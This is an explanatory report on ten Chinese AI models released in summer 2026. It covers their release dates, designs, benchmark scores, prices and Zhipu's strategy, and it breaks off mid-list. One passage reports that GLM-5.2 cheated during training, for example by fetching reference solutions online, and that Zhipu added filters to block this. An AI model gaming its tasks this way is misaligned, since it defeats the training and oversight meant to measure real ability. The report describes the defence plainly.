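# Ten AI models from nine Chinese firms, June to August 2026

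## Where the count of nine firms and ten models comes from

In the summer of 2026, Chinese technology companies released at least ten notable AI models in about eleven weeks. Nearly all of them are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use them to answer questions, write software and run agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The Chinese models' main rivals are American models: OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. By August the best Chinese models scored fairly close to these on several public tests and usually cost much less, and newspapers in several countries had begun to count the releases.

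The figure of nine firms and ten models in 70 days is one result of that counting. It is roughly right, but the closest reconstruction has eight firms and 74 days, and the ninth firm remains unidentified.

Four of the eight firms are start-ups. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 for a cheap reasoning model. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University. MiniMax, in Shanghai, develops language and video models. The other four are giants that earn their money from other businesses: Alibaba from online shopping and cloud computing, Tencent from games and the messaging app WeChat, ByteDance from short video (it created TikTok), and Meituan from food delivery.

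### The route of the claim

Francis Fong, a Hong Kong IT and telecom expert, wrote in The Standard on 24 August 2026 that nine major Chinese firms had unveiled ten "next-generation" models in "a rapid 70-day surge". He gave three examples, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but no source for the count. The same numbers had appeared on 14 August in *70天超10款模型* ("More than ten models in 70 days", 2026), a digest from IT之家, the Chinese technology site known in English as IThome. The digest credits the count to a Seoul Economic Daily article published the same day.

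Fong probably worked from this digest or a copy of it. IT之家 had combined the Korean report with a separate CNBC article about Western companies that use Chinese technology, and Fong's column includes both the Korean article's test scores and costs for V4 Pro and CNBC's example of Ford's battery partnership with the Chinese manufacturer CATL. The figure of 70 days also suggests this link, because it appears in the digest's headline. The body of the digest says only that the Korean count runs from June, so the 70 may be an editor's rounding. The wording also became stronger in Hong Kong, where "AI companies" became "major" firms and their models became "next-generation" ones.

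According to IT之家, the Korean article did not list all ten models, so IT之家's editors compiled a list from their own earlier coverage. They left out models for robots and said the real total was above ten. The table below uses their dates, and its last column also draws on other reports.

| Date (2026) | Model | Firm | Kind of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | New model |
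| 12 June | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | New model |
| 30 June | LongCat-2.0 | Meituan | New model |
| 6 July | Hy3 | Tencent | Official version; preview in use by 22 June |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | New model |
| 31 July | Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | New video model |
| 31 July | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | Official version; preview on 24 April |
| 3 August | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Official version; preview in July |
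| 13 August | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Official version; preview on 24 April |
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | New model |

Other sources largely confirm the list's dates. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026), dates V4 Pro to 13 August, and Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, confirms both releases of 31 July. The South Korean paper Financial News (2026) dates Kimi K3 to 17 July, a day later than the list, but Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) agrees with the list's date of 16 July.

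### Does the count hold?

If ten models came from nine firms, exactly one firm had two models. The list has two such firms, DeepSeek and Zhipu, so its ten models come from only eight firms. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on the day the Korean article came out, and the reporters may well have finished their count before then. Without GLM-5.3, the list has nine models from eight firms, and adding one model from another firm would give the published figure.

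That company may be Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. Its MiMo-V2.5 was the most used model in July on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, according to the ranking that Liu reproduced. But heavy use in July is weak evidence of a summer release. SBS Star's *“Don’t Sell!” As U.S. Blocks Claude, Chinese AI Sweeps the Market* shows that MiMo-V2.5 was already among the most used models on 22 June, and neither report dates a Xiaomi release to the period. Another candidate is Kuaishou, a short-video company whose video generator, Kling, competes with ByteDance's Seedance. 凤凰网's *中国AI闪电战* (2026) ("China's AI blitz"), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, mentions Kling but gives no release date.

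Xiaomi seems the more likely of the two, though the evidence is inconclusive. The Korean article covered progress in reasoning, coding and agents, and Kling does none of these. But by that standard Seedance 2.5 would not count either, and ByteDance would need another model to stay on the list.

There are 74 days from 1 June to 14 August, or 73 if the count stops at V4 Pro. Both round to 70.

The count depends more on what qualifies as a release. If video models qualify, the list ought to include MiniMax H3, which makes clips of up to 15 seconds with sound. Liu reported that MiniMax launched it on the same Friday as Seedance 2.5. Adding it would give eleven models and still eight firms. Four of the ten models are official versions, meaning finished releases that replace an earlier public preview of the same name. DeepSeek released previews of both V4 models on 24 April, according to Asia Business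 Daily's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI 'V4'*. Counting only language models that first became public on or after 1 June would give six, or seven if Tencent's preview of Hy3 also dates from June.

Other journalists counted differently. 凤凰网 relayed Bloomberg's 4 August count of five major models in eight weeks: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, Seedance 2.5, V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The South Korean business daily Edaily (이데일리) reported the same number that day in *"연내 美 넘는다"…中, 8주 만에 최첨단 AI모델 5개 줄공개* (2026). The Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体) counted nine flagship models in July alone in *一个月9款旗舰，大模型进入“月抛”时代？*, but included American ones such as Claude Opus 5. American developers were releasing models at a similar pace. Of the four "frontier launches" that Artificial Analysis counted in eight days of July, only Kimi K3 was Chinese.

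### Is an official version a new model?

The answer depends on how developers train a language model. They first train a base model on a very large amount of text, which is the long and expensive part. The two V4 models were trained on about 33 trillion tokens, according to the South Korean technology site Digital Today. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on selected examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Post-training can improve a skill such as coding without changing the model's size or structure.

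For the V4 Flash of 31 July, DeepSeek kept the structure and size of the April preview and redid only the post-training, as IT之家 noted. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also treats the release as a fine-tune. On a strict view, it is the spring's model with 98 days of further work. But DeepSeek reported, in the announcement that Liu covered, that the new Flash scored far above the preview of V4 Pro, a model more than five times its size. A rule that excluded official versions would therefore leave out some of the summer's larger improvements. It seems more sensible to count them and drop the phrase "next-generation".

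### Open weights and mixture of experts

Many of the Chinese models differ from the leading American ones in what their makers publish. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model puts those numbers online for anyone to download, run and modify. If a model is closed, its maker doesn't publish the weights, and customers can use it only through the maker's service or a licensed partner.

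Other companies can therefore sell access to an open model. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*, a data sheet in Japanese, lists eight providers for V4 Pro, including DeepSeek. An ordinary user can download the model but needs a rack of specialised chips to run it at a useful speed, because its 1.6 trillion parameters would fill 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte each.

A model that large would also need a lot of computation for each answer if it used all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts design avoids this. Some of the model's layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, largely determine how much computation that token takes. V4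 Flash has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active, or under 5 per cent, by Digital Today's figures. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active, about 3 per cent. Each token in V4 Pro therefore takes roughly a thirty-third of the computation that a conventional model of the same size would need, but the model needs just as much memory.

### Tokens, prices and the cost of a task

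Developers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send it text and receive its response. They pay per million tokens, at one price for the text they send (input) and a higher one for the text the model produces (output). Fortune (2026) reported that in July a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from V4 Pro. At those prices, a 3,000-word document, or about 4,000 tokens, would cost 20 cents from Fable, just under 2 cents from GLM-5.2 and about a third of a cent from V4 Pro.

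The output price, which most comparisons quote, can be a poor guide to the cost of running an agent. At each step the software typically sends the model the whole history of the task again, so input grows much faster than output. When Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran V4 Pro through its set of benchmarks (standard tests), the model took in 13 billion tokens and produced 119 million, a ratio of more than a hundred to one, according to the firm's data sheet. Providers discount input that they have recently processed and stored, and for V4 Pro the discount is 97 per cent. At the sheet's input price of $1.32 per million tokens, the input would cost about $17,000 with no discount and about $500 if all of it qualified. The output, at $3.96 per million, would cost about $470.

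Cost per task is meant to be a fairer measure. Artificial Analysis adds up everything a model consumed on its tests and averages it per task, so a model with low token prices loses some of its advantage if it uses many tokens. The Korean article's figures, which Fong repeated, are costs per task: $0.06 for V4 Pro and $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, or 39 times as much. The gap in output prices was smaller. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable, according to 钛媒体, which implies $25 per million output tokens, about 29 times V4 Pro's July price.

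### How the rankings work

The claim that V4 Pro was narrowing the gap with American models depends on a score of 53, against 61 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5. IT之家 described the 53 as a score for agents. It is in fact the model's overall result on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) published the weights for version 4.1:

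- GDPval-AA, realistic office work: 20 per cent
- Terminal-Bench, tasks on a computer's command line: 16 per cent
- τ³-Bench Banking, customer service at a simulated bank: 14 per cent
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard academic questions: 12 per cent
- AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge: 8 per cent for accuracy and 4 per cent for not making things up
- SciCode, scientific programming: 8 per cent
- GPQA (graduate-level science), AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) and CritPt (research physics): 6 per cent each

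The first three entries test agents and together carry half the weight. A ten-point gain on Terminal-Bench alone would add 1.6 points to a model's Index score, while the same gain on GPQA would add only 0.6. The ten-point gap between V4 Pro and Opus 5 could therefore reflect a moderate deficit everywhere or a large one in agent work, and readers cannot tell which from the total alone.

The scores 53, 61 and 63 come from version 4.1.1, a small revision of 6 August in which Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers and updated the banking test. It ranked Opus 5 first at 63, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* confirms the 61 for Sol at its highest effort setting. Later versions use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine tests in four equal categories: knowledge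 work, coding, science and general. On that version the same V4 Pro, with unchanged parameters, scores 23 because the tests are harder. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and author, therefore warns against comparing totals across versions.

Cost per task changed too, rising about thirtyfold from $0.06 to $1.77. DeepSeek had raised its prices in the meantime, but its output price rose only about four and a half times, so most of the increase probably comes from longer tasks.

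The Index mainly measures how well models handle English text, so it cannot score a video model such as Seedance 2.5. A model's ability to write Chinese has little effect on its score.

Arena, the other ranking that recurs in coverage of these models, is based on people's preferences. A visitor to the site types a request, two models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response before learning which model produced it. A statistical method related to chess ratings turns the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual chess scale, if models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). Equal ratings give 50 per cent, and a lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent.

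Arena keeps separate tables for different kinds of work. 钛媒体 reported that Kimi K3 entered the table for front-end programming, the visible part of websites and apps, in first place with 1,679 points. By the formula, it would win about 64 per cent of votes against a model with 1,579. Voters judge what they can see and try in a few minutes, so an attractive page helps a lot and a hidden error may not count against the model. Most tests in the Index check answers against a fixed standard, but GDPval-AA, which has the most weight, compares models' work and rates them on a chess-style scale, as Arena does. A model can therefore do well on one ranking and much less well on the other.

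## Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

In June 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model for programming and long agent tasks. It reads and writes only text. At release, it had the highest Intelligence Index score of any open-weight model, and its output cost about a sixth as much per token as that of the leading American models. Zhipu then trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3, which it released on 14 August. Most of the improvement is in agent work.

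### Size and design

Both models descend from GLM-5, which Zhipu released on 11 February. According to Zhipu's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters (40 billion active), about twice as many as GLM-4.5, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. The technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes a first training phase of 27 trillion tokens and a second that extended the context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, from 4,000 tokens to 200,000.

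GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 are both this size. Zhipu trained GLM-5.1 to keep making progress in long sessions, where GLM-5 tended to try familiar techniques early and then stall. GLM-5.2's context window is five times as long as GLM-5.1's, at about a million tokens or 1,500 pages.

Some sources give 753 billion parameters for GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* explains that this is the number in the published files, while 744 billion is Zhipu's figure for the family. The difference is about the size of one of the model's large layers, so the higher number probably includes an extra layer that drafts tokens. At two bytes per parameter, the files take up 1.51 terabytes.

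The model has 78 layers, and all but the first three use a mixture of experts. In each of those 75 layers, the router sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, and one additional expert processes every token.

The main change in GLM-5.2 is to attention, the step in each layer where the model draws on earlier tokens to process the current one. Comparing every token with all earlier ones takes a lot of computation in long texts, so GLM-5 adopted a method from DeepSeek in which a small component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens and selects the top 2,048. Attention then uses only those, about one in 500 when the context window is full.

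But the indexer still has to scan the whole text, and in GLM-5 it did so in every layer. In GLM-5.2 it runs in one layer out of four, and the next three reuse its selection, a method Zhipu calls IndexShare. This works because neighbouring layers mostly pick the same tokens. Raschka notes that an earlier study, IndexCache, found an overlap of 70 to 100 per cent.

Zhipu reports that IndexShare cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens. Raschka warns against reading this as a 2.9-fold speed-up, since the model must still store and move a large amount of data about the earlier text. In the IndexCache study, a smaller model that kept a quarter of its indexers processed its input up to 1.82 times as fast and generated text up to 1.48 times as fast.

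Zhipu also changed its reinforcement learning method. For earlier models, it had compared several attempts at the same task and rewarded those that beat the average. GLM-5.2's tasks ran so long that Zhipu had to cut the attempts into pieces, which made averages impractical, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu switched to a method in which a second model, the critic, judges each attempt separately.

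GLM-5.2 also cheated in training more often than GLM-5.1, for instance by fetching a reference solution from the internet. Zhipu added a filter that flagged suspicious steps and a language model that judged whether they were cheating. If a step was judged to be cheating, the system blocked it and returned dummy data so that training could continue.

### When it came out

Sources date the release of GLM-5.2 to 12, 13, 16 or 17 June, partly because Zhipu released it in two steps. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan got access on 13 June and the open weights followed on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Zhipu's documentation, *GLM-5.2*, confirms that subscribers had the model before the official release. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* (2026) also dates the weights to 16 June.

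*中国大模型进化* ("The evolution of China's large models"), an article by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai, gives 17 June as the date of the open release. The time difference may explain this, because the evening of 16 June in Europe is already 17 June in Beijing. It can't explain the 12 June date in IT之家's list, because it would make a Chinese source's date later, not earlier. The best-supported dates are 13 June for subscribers and 16 June for everyone else.

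### Speculative decoding

A language model normally produces one token per pass through its layers. On each pass the chips have to fetch the active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking several tokens in one pass is therefore much quicker than producing them one at a time. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens. In GLM-5.2 the draft model is a single extra layer attached to the main model.
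2. The main model runs once over all the proposed tokens and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. It goes through the proposals from left to right. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the main model gives it p, the main model accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). With q = 0.60 and p = 0.45, the chance is 75 per cent.
4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens that the draft model had underrated, in proportion to p − q, and the drafting starts again from there.

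Under this rule, the output has the same probability distribution as text generated by the main model alone, so the method saves time without lowering quality.

The saving depends on how many tokens the main model accepts per pass. Zhipu reported an average of 4.56 with GLM-5.1's method and 5.47 with GLM-5.2's, a rise of 20 per cent. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the main model would need 1,000 passes without drafting, about 219 with GLM-5.1's method and about 183 with GLM-5.2's. The newer method therefore needs 17 per cent fewer passes than the older one, or 14 per cent fewer if Zhipu's averages leave out the token that the main model adds at the end of each pass. Either way, most of the saving comes from drafting itself, which GLM-5.1 already had.

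Zhipu made three changes to the drafting. Reusing the indexer's selection and stored data from one draft step to the next raised the average to 5.10. Rejection sampling, the kind of rule in step 3, raised it to 5.29, and a new training objective raised it to 5.47. The objective penalises the total variation distance between the two models' probabilities, which for a single token equals the chance of a rejection. Raschka cautions that the figures can't show how much IndexShare would contribute alone, because Zhipu added the changes one after another.

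GLM-5.2 cost the same per token as GLM-5.1, so this saving didn't lower the price for customers. They may have got faster responses, and whoever ran the model needed less chip time for the same text.

### Results against the American models

On version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 at its highest effort setting, 11 points more than GLM-5.1. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) placed it ahead of MiniMax M3 and the preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which both scored 44. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55.

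The higher score came partly from longer reasoning. GLM-5.2 produced 43,000 output tokens per task, against 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Token prices were unchanged, so the cost per task rose from $0.25 to $0.46. The V4 Pro preview cost $0.05 per task.

In Code Arena, Arena's ranking for web development, GLM-5.2 came second with 1,593 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,654. The 61-point gap means voters would prefer GLM-5.2's work over Fable 5's about 41 per cent of the time. 吕 reported that GLM-5.2 came first "among available models", which is consistent with second place overall because Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 just before the release.

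Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, has results on many more agent tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Who tested GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE (very hard software projects) | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 | Proximal |
| PostTrainBench (improving other language models) | 34.3 | 20.1 | 37.2 | 28.4 | The test's makers |
| SWE-Marathon (many hours of programming) | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | Abundant AI |
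| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 81.0 | 63.5 | 85.0 | 84.0 | Zhipu |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing reported software faults) | 62.1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 | Zhipu |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 46.2 | 18.0 | 58.0 | 70.0 | Zhipu |
| NL2Repo (a whole program from a description) | 48.9 | 42.7 | 69.7 | 50.7 | Zhipu |
| MCP-Atlas (using outside tools) | 76.8 | 71.8 | 77.8 | 75.3 | Zhipu |

GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 on five of these eight tests and Opus 4.8 on none. It trailed Opus 4.8 by less than a point on FrontierSWE, but Opus 4.8 scored twice as high on SWE-Marathon.

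The first three results are the most trustworthy because outside organisations ran those tests, all with a million-token window and maximum effort. Zhipu chose the conditions for most of the others. On SWE-bench Pro, it gave the model specially written instructions and a 400,000-token window, and on DeepSWE it allowed two hours per task with no internet access.

Zhipu seems to have reported its scores fairly honestly on the tests that Artificial Analysis also ran. Artificial Analysis measured 78 per cent on Terminal-Bench, against Zhipu's 81, and 89 per cent on the science test GPQA, against Zhipu's 91.2. Zhipu's card also gives Opus 4.8 a higher PostTrainBench score than the 34.1 in DeepLearning.AI's article, which ranks GLM-5.2 first as a result. The card's figure is probably more reliable, since Zhipu had no reason to overstate a competitor's score.

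The card's comparison on Humanity's Last Exam is unfair because Zhipu tested GLM-5.2 only on the questions without images, while the scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cover the full set. It is hard to tell whether this favors GLM-5.2 or its rivals.

Willison tried the model on his own informal test, in which models write code that draws a picture. It drew a very good animated pelican on a bicycle, but its opossum on a scooter was poor and much worse than GLM-5.1's.

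### Licence and price

Zhipu published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Zhipu charged $1.40 per million input tokens through its API, $0.26 per million for input the service had recently stored, and $4.40 per million output tokens. Nine companies offered the model on OpenRouter in June, nearly all at Zhipu's price. Willison lists $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8 and $30 for GPT-5.5.

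This was expensive by Chinese standards, and Zhipu had been raising its prices. GLM-5 cost $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output in February, according to *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. DeepLearning.AI reported that Zhipu's monthly coding plans ran from $12.60 to $112 when it covered GLM-5.2, and from $18 to $168 when it covered GLM-5.3.

### What GLM-5.3 changed

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all its gains come from post-training. Zhipu gave it a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, modelled on long engineering jobs. In one, the model had to find out why a training system had slowed down, fix the problem and prove that the fix did no harm.

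Zhipu needed more of these tasks than its staff could write, so agents built many of them, as DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Automatic graders scored the model's attempts. Zhipu used a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one, which guards against rewarding the model for unfinished work.

The claimed 50 per cent improvement refers to Z.ai Code Bench, a private test that outsiders can't repeat. GLM-5.2 completed 23.4 per cent of the tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 34.5 per cent, a gain of 11 percentage points, or 47 per cent in relative terms. GLM-5.3 also used fewer tokens, about 75,000 per task compared with 96,000 for GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5 completed 39.5 per cent of the tasks and used 57,000 tokens per task.

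Outside tests also showed a clear improvement. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, 7 points above GLM-5.2, level with Kimi K3 and 3 points behind Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.2's score had risen from 51 to 53, probably because the Index was revised that month. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, more than GLM-5.2's $0.44 but less than a third of the cost of Claude Opus 5.

The gain was largest in practical work. On the office-work test GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis rated GLM-5.3 at 1,769 and GLM-5.2 at 1,508. On the standard Elo scale, that gap means a judge would prefer the newer model's work about 82 per cent of the time. GLM-5.3 also scored slightly higher than Fable 5 (1,743) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1,730). The gain on academic questions was much smaller. GLM-5.3 answered 42.3 per cent of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, up from about 40 per cent for GLM-5.2 in June.

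Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* also reports gains on public tests, but some of the comparisons use scores obtained under different conditions. It lists an increase from 81.0 to 88.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while the 81.0 came from a different tool. GLM-5.2 had scored 82.7 in Claude Code, so the gain with the same tool is about 5.5 points rather than 7.2.

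The card lists a DeepSWE score of 66.9 for GLM-5.3, from runs with a six-hour limit, and repeats GLM-5.2's June score of 46.2, from runs with a two-hour limit. GLM-5.3 is very likely better at these tasks, but the longer limit may account for some of the difference. The card also leaves out Opus 5, which is at the top of the Index.

GLM-5.3 also became much better at attacking software. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known faults into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Zhipu had expected slower progress, and it held back the weights for further safety checks. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu published them on 25 August under a licence close to MIT, with an extra clause that applies above $10 billion.

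Later tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is a specialist. It scored 41.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against Kimi K3's 12.6 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)*. But it scored only half as much as Kimi K3 on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over professional documents. It scores 32 on version 5.0.1 of the Index, against 23 for V4 Pro, and costs $5.01 per task, nearly three times as much.

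### GLM-5.3-Flash

In late August Zhipu also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion total parameters and 18 billion active. Despite its name, it has a newly trained base model and isn't a reduced GLM-5.3. It can also process images and video, as DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reports. Zhipu had first offered it anonymously on OpenRouter as "Ox Alpha", running entirely on Chinese chips, according to the company's post *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*. It had also offered GLM-5 there anonymously in February, as "Pony Alpha".

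Flash costs $0.50 per million output tokens, about a ninth of GLM-5.3's price, and Zhipu published it under the MIT licence. In Arena's coding table for the last week of August, which 凤凰网 reproduced, Flash came seventh with 1,535 points and GLM-5.3 sixteenth with 1,528. The gap is smaller than either model's margin of error (18 and 14 points), so the votes show no real difference between the two. The cheaper model may well be enough for the short requests that Arena's visitors type.

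### Research before revenue

Zhipu rose largely because it decided in early 2025 to concentrate on coding. By March 2026 its platform for selling access to models was earning 1.7 billion yuan a year, 60 times as much as a year before, according to 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) ("Zhipu founder Tang Jie publishes internal letter").

In that letter, of 11 July, Tang announced a two-year plan called "Touch High". Zhipu would not seek short-term income from applications and would aim at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. 每日经济新闻's *两家大模型公司“前后脚”发布内部信* (2026) ("Two large-model companies publish internal letters in quick succession") lists four areas of work:

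- models that remember and learn throughout a long project, and can divide a goal such as designing a cancer drug into thousands of smaller tasks
- teams of specialised agents that review one another's code and share out resources
- models that train on data they generate themselves and rewrite their own code inside a secure environment
- safety research, above all on how a model's internal parts produce its decisions

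Tang promised resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, for the safety work. That would be more than ten times Zhipu's 2025 revenue, which was $106 million according to *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026).

Tang argued that the real business opportunities come from raising the upper limit of what AI can do, and that adjusting products matters much less. Zhipu's history partly supports this, since its revenue grew after its models got better at coding. But investors had at times valued the company at over a trillion Hong Kong dollars ($128 billion), about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue, a price that only large eventual profits could justify. A lead in model quality can also be brief. Zhipu's shares fell 40 per cent in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, less than a week after the letter.

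Zhipu kept selling in the meantime. It made GLM-5.3 by further training an existing base model, improving the coding skills that its subscribers pay for. GLM-5.3-Flash has a new base model, so it fits the letter's emphasis on basic research better, though Zhipu also put it on sale immediately. The plan seems to have meant spending more on research while the business grew, with help from the money raised in a share sale that summer.

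## Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and Tencent's Hy3

Meituan and Tencent, two companies that earn their money outside AI, both released open-weight language models in summer 2026. Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them for each token and has a context window of a million tokens. Tencent released the official version of Hy3 on 6 July, with 295 billion parameters (21 billion active) and a context window of 256,000 tokens. Despite their difference in size, the two models scored within two points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, a hard programming test.

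Neither model was entirely new to the public. Tencent had launched a preview of Hy3 on 23 April (Tencent, 2026). LongCat-2.0 had run anonymously on OpenRouter as "Owl Alpha", according to 王's *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* ("Meituan open-sources LongCat-2.0"). Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026) reports that the trial lasted two months. The strict count of language models that first became public on or after 1 June therefore falls from six to five.

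### Computing cost and memory

The two models differ much more in the memory they need than in the computation they do:

| | LongCat-2.0 | Hy3 | LongCat-2.0 relative to Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1,600 billion | 295 billion | 5.4 times |
| Active parameters per token | 48 billion on average | 21 billion | 2.3 times |
| Active share | 3.0% | 7.1% | 0.4 times |
| Arithmetic operations per token | about 96 billion | about 42 billion | 2.3 times |
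| Memory at two bytes per parameter | 3.2 terabytes | 590 gigabytes | 5.4 times |

The arithmetic follows a common rule of thumb of one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. It leaves out attention, which requires more computation as the text gets longer. Memory depends on the total parameter count because the chips have to hold every expert, since the router may pick any of them for the next token.

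LongCat-2.0 has 5.4 times as many parameters as Hy3 in which to store what it has learned, but does only 2.3 times as much arithmetic per token. If the models used every parameter for every token, LongCat-2.0 would need 33 times as much arithmetic and Hy3 would need 14 times as much.

At two bytes per parameter, Hy3 takes up about 74 gigabytes of memory on each of eight chips, nearly all that a common 80-gigabyte chip has, so in its model card, *Hy3*, Tencent recommends chips with more memory. LongCat-2.0 needs at least forty 80-gigabyte chips at the same precision. Even pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit*, a version compressed to about 2.5 bits per parameter, would take up about 500 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any personal computer has.

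Large sparse models are most economical for services with a lot of traffic. When a server handles a single user, its chips read only the active parameters from memory for each token. A busy server processes tokens from many users in one pass, and those tokens need different experts. Hy3 sends each token to 8 of the 192 experts in a layer. If it chose them at random, the share of experts used in a pass of n tokens would be 1 − (1 − 8/192)^n, which is 88 per cent for 50 tokens and 99 per cent for 100. The server then reads nearly the whole model, but it does so once for all 100 tokens. A company with few users would need just as much memory and leave most of it idle.

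A higher total parameter count doesn't guarantee a better model either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the base model of Tencent's *Hy3 preview* scored 87.4, while Kimi K2's base model, which has 1,043 billion parameters, scored 88.2. On the harder MMLU-Pro, they were only 0.2 points apart. Kimi K2 dates from 2025, so Tencent's newer data and methods may have made up for its model's smaller size.

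### How LongCat-2.0 works

Meituan took much of LongCat-2.0's design from the 560-billion-parameter model it described in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). That model has "zero-computation experts", which return a token's data unchanged. When the router picks some of these, the token passes through fewer real experts and needs less computation.

LongCat-2.0 uses between 33 billion and 56 billion parameters per token, as 杨 (2026) reported in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* ("Meituan releases LongCat-2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips"). Even the simplest token uses 59 per cent of the maximum, so 杨 exaggerated in writing that simple tokens consume no computing power.

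LongCat-Flash also introduced a shortcut between parts of the network. The experts of such a large model are spread across many chips, so the system has to send each token's data to the right chips and collect the results. The shortcut lets the chips do other calculations while the data travels.

About 135 billion of LongCat-2.0's parameters, or 8 per cent, are outside the experts, in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. Every language model first uses a table to convert each token into a list of numbers. LongCat-2.0 also looks up sequences of up to five tokens, so a phrase such as "New York Stock Exchange" can have its own entry. A lookup takes almost no arithmetic, however large the table is.

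Meituan explains in its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, that its mixture of experts was already past the most efficient level of sparsity, so further parameters helped more in the tables than in the experts. But in Meituan's experiments this advantage disappeared when the tables held more than half of all parameters, according to Tabbit, and the company kept them below 10 per cent.

For long texts, Meituan adapted the DeepSeek method that Zhipu also uses, in which an indexer selects the earlier tokens that matter most. It made three changes:

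- The indexer picks some of its tokens in unbroken runs, which chips can read from memory faster than scattered ones.
- It runs once for every two layers. In GLM-5.2 it runs once for every four.
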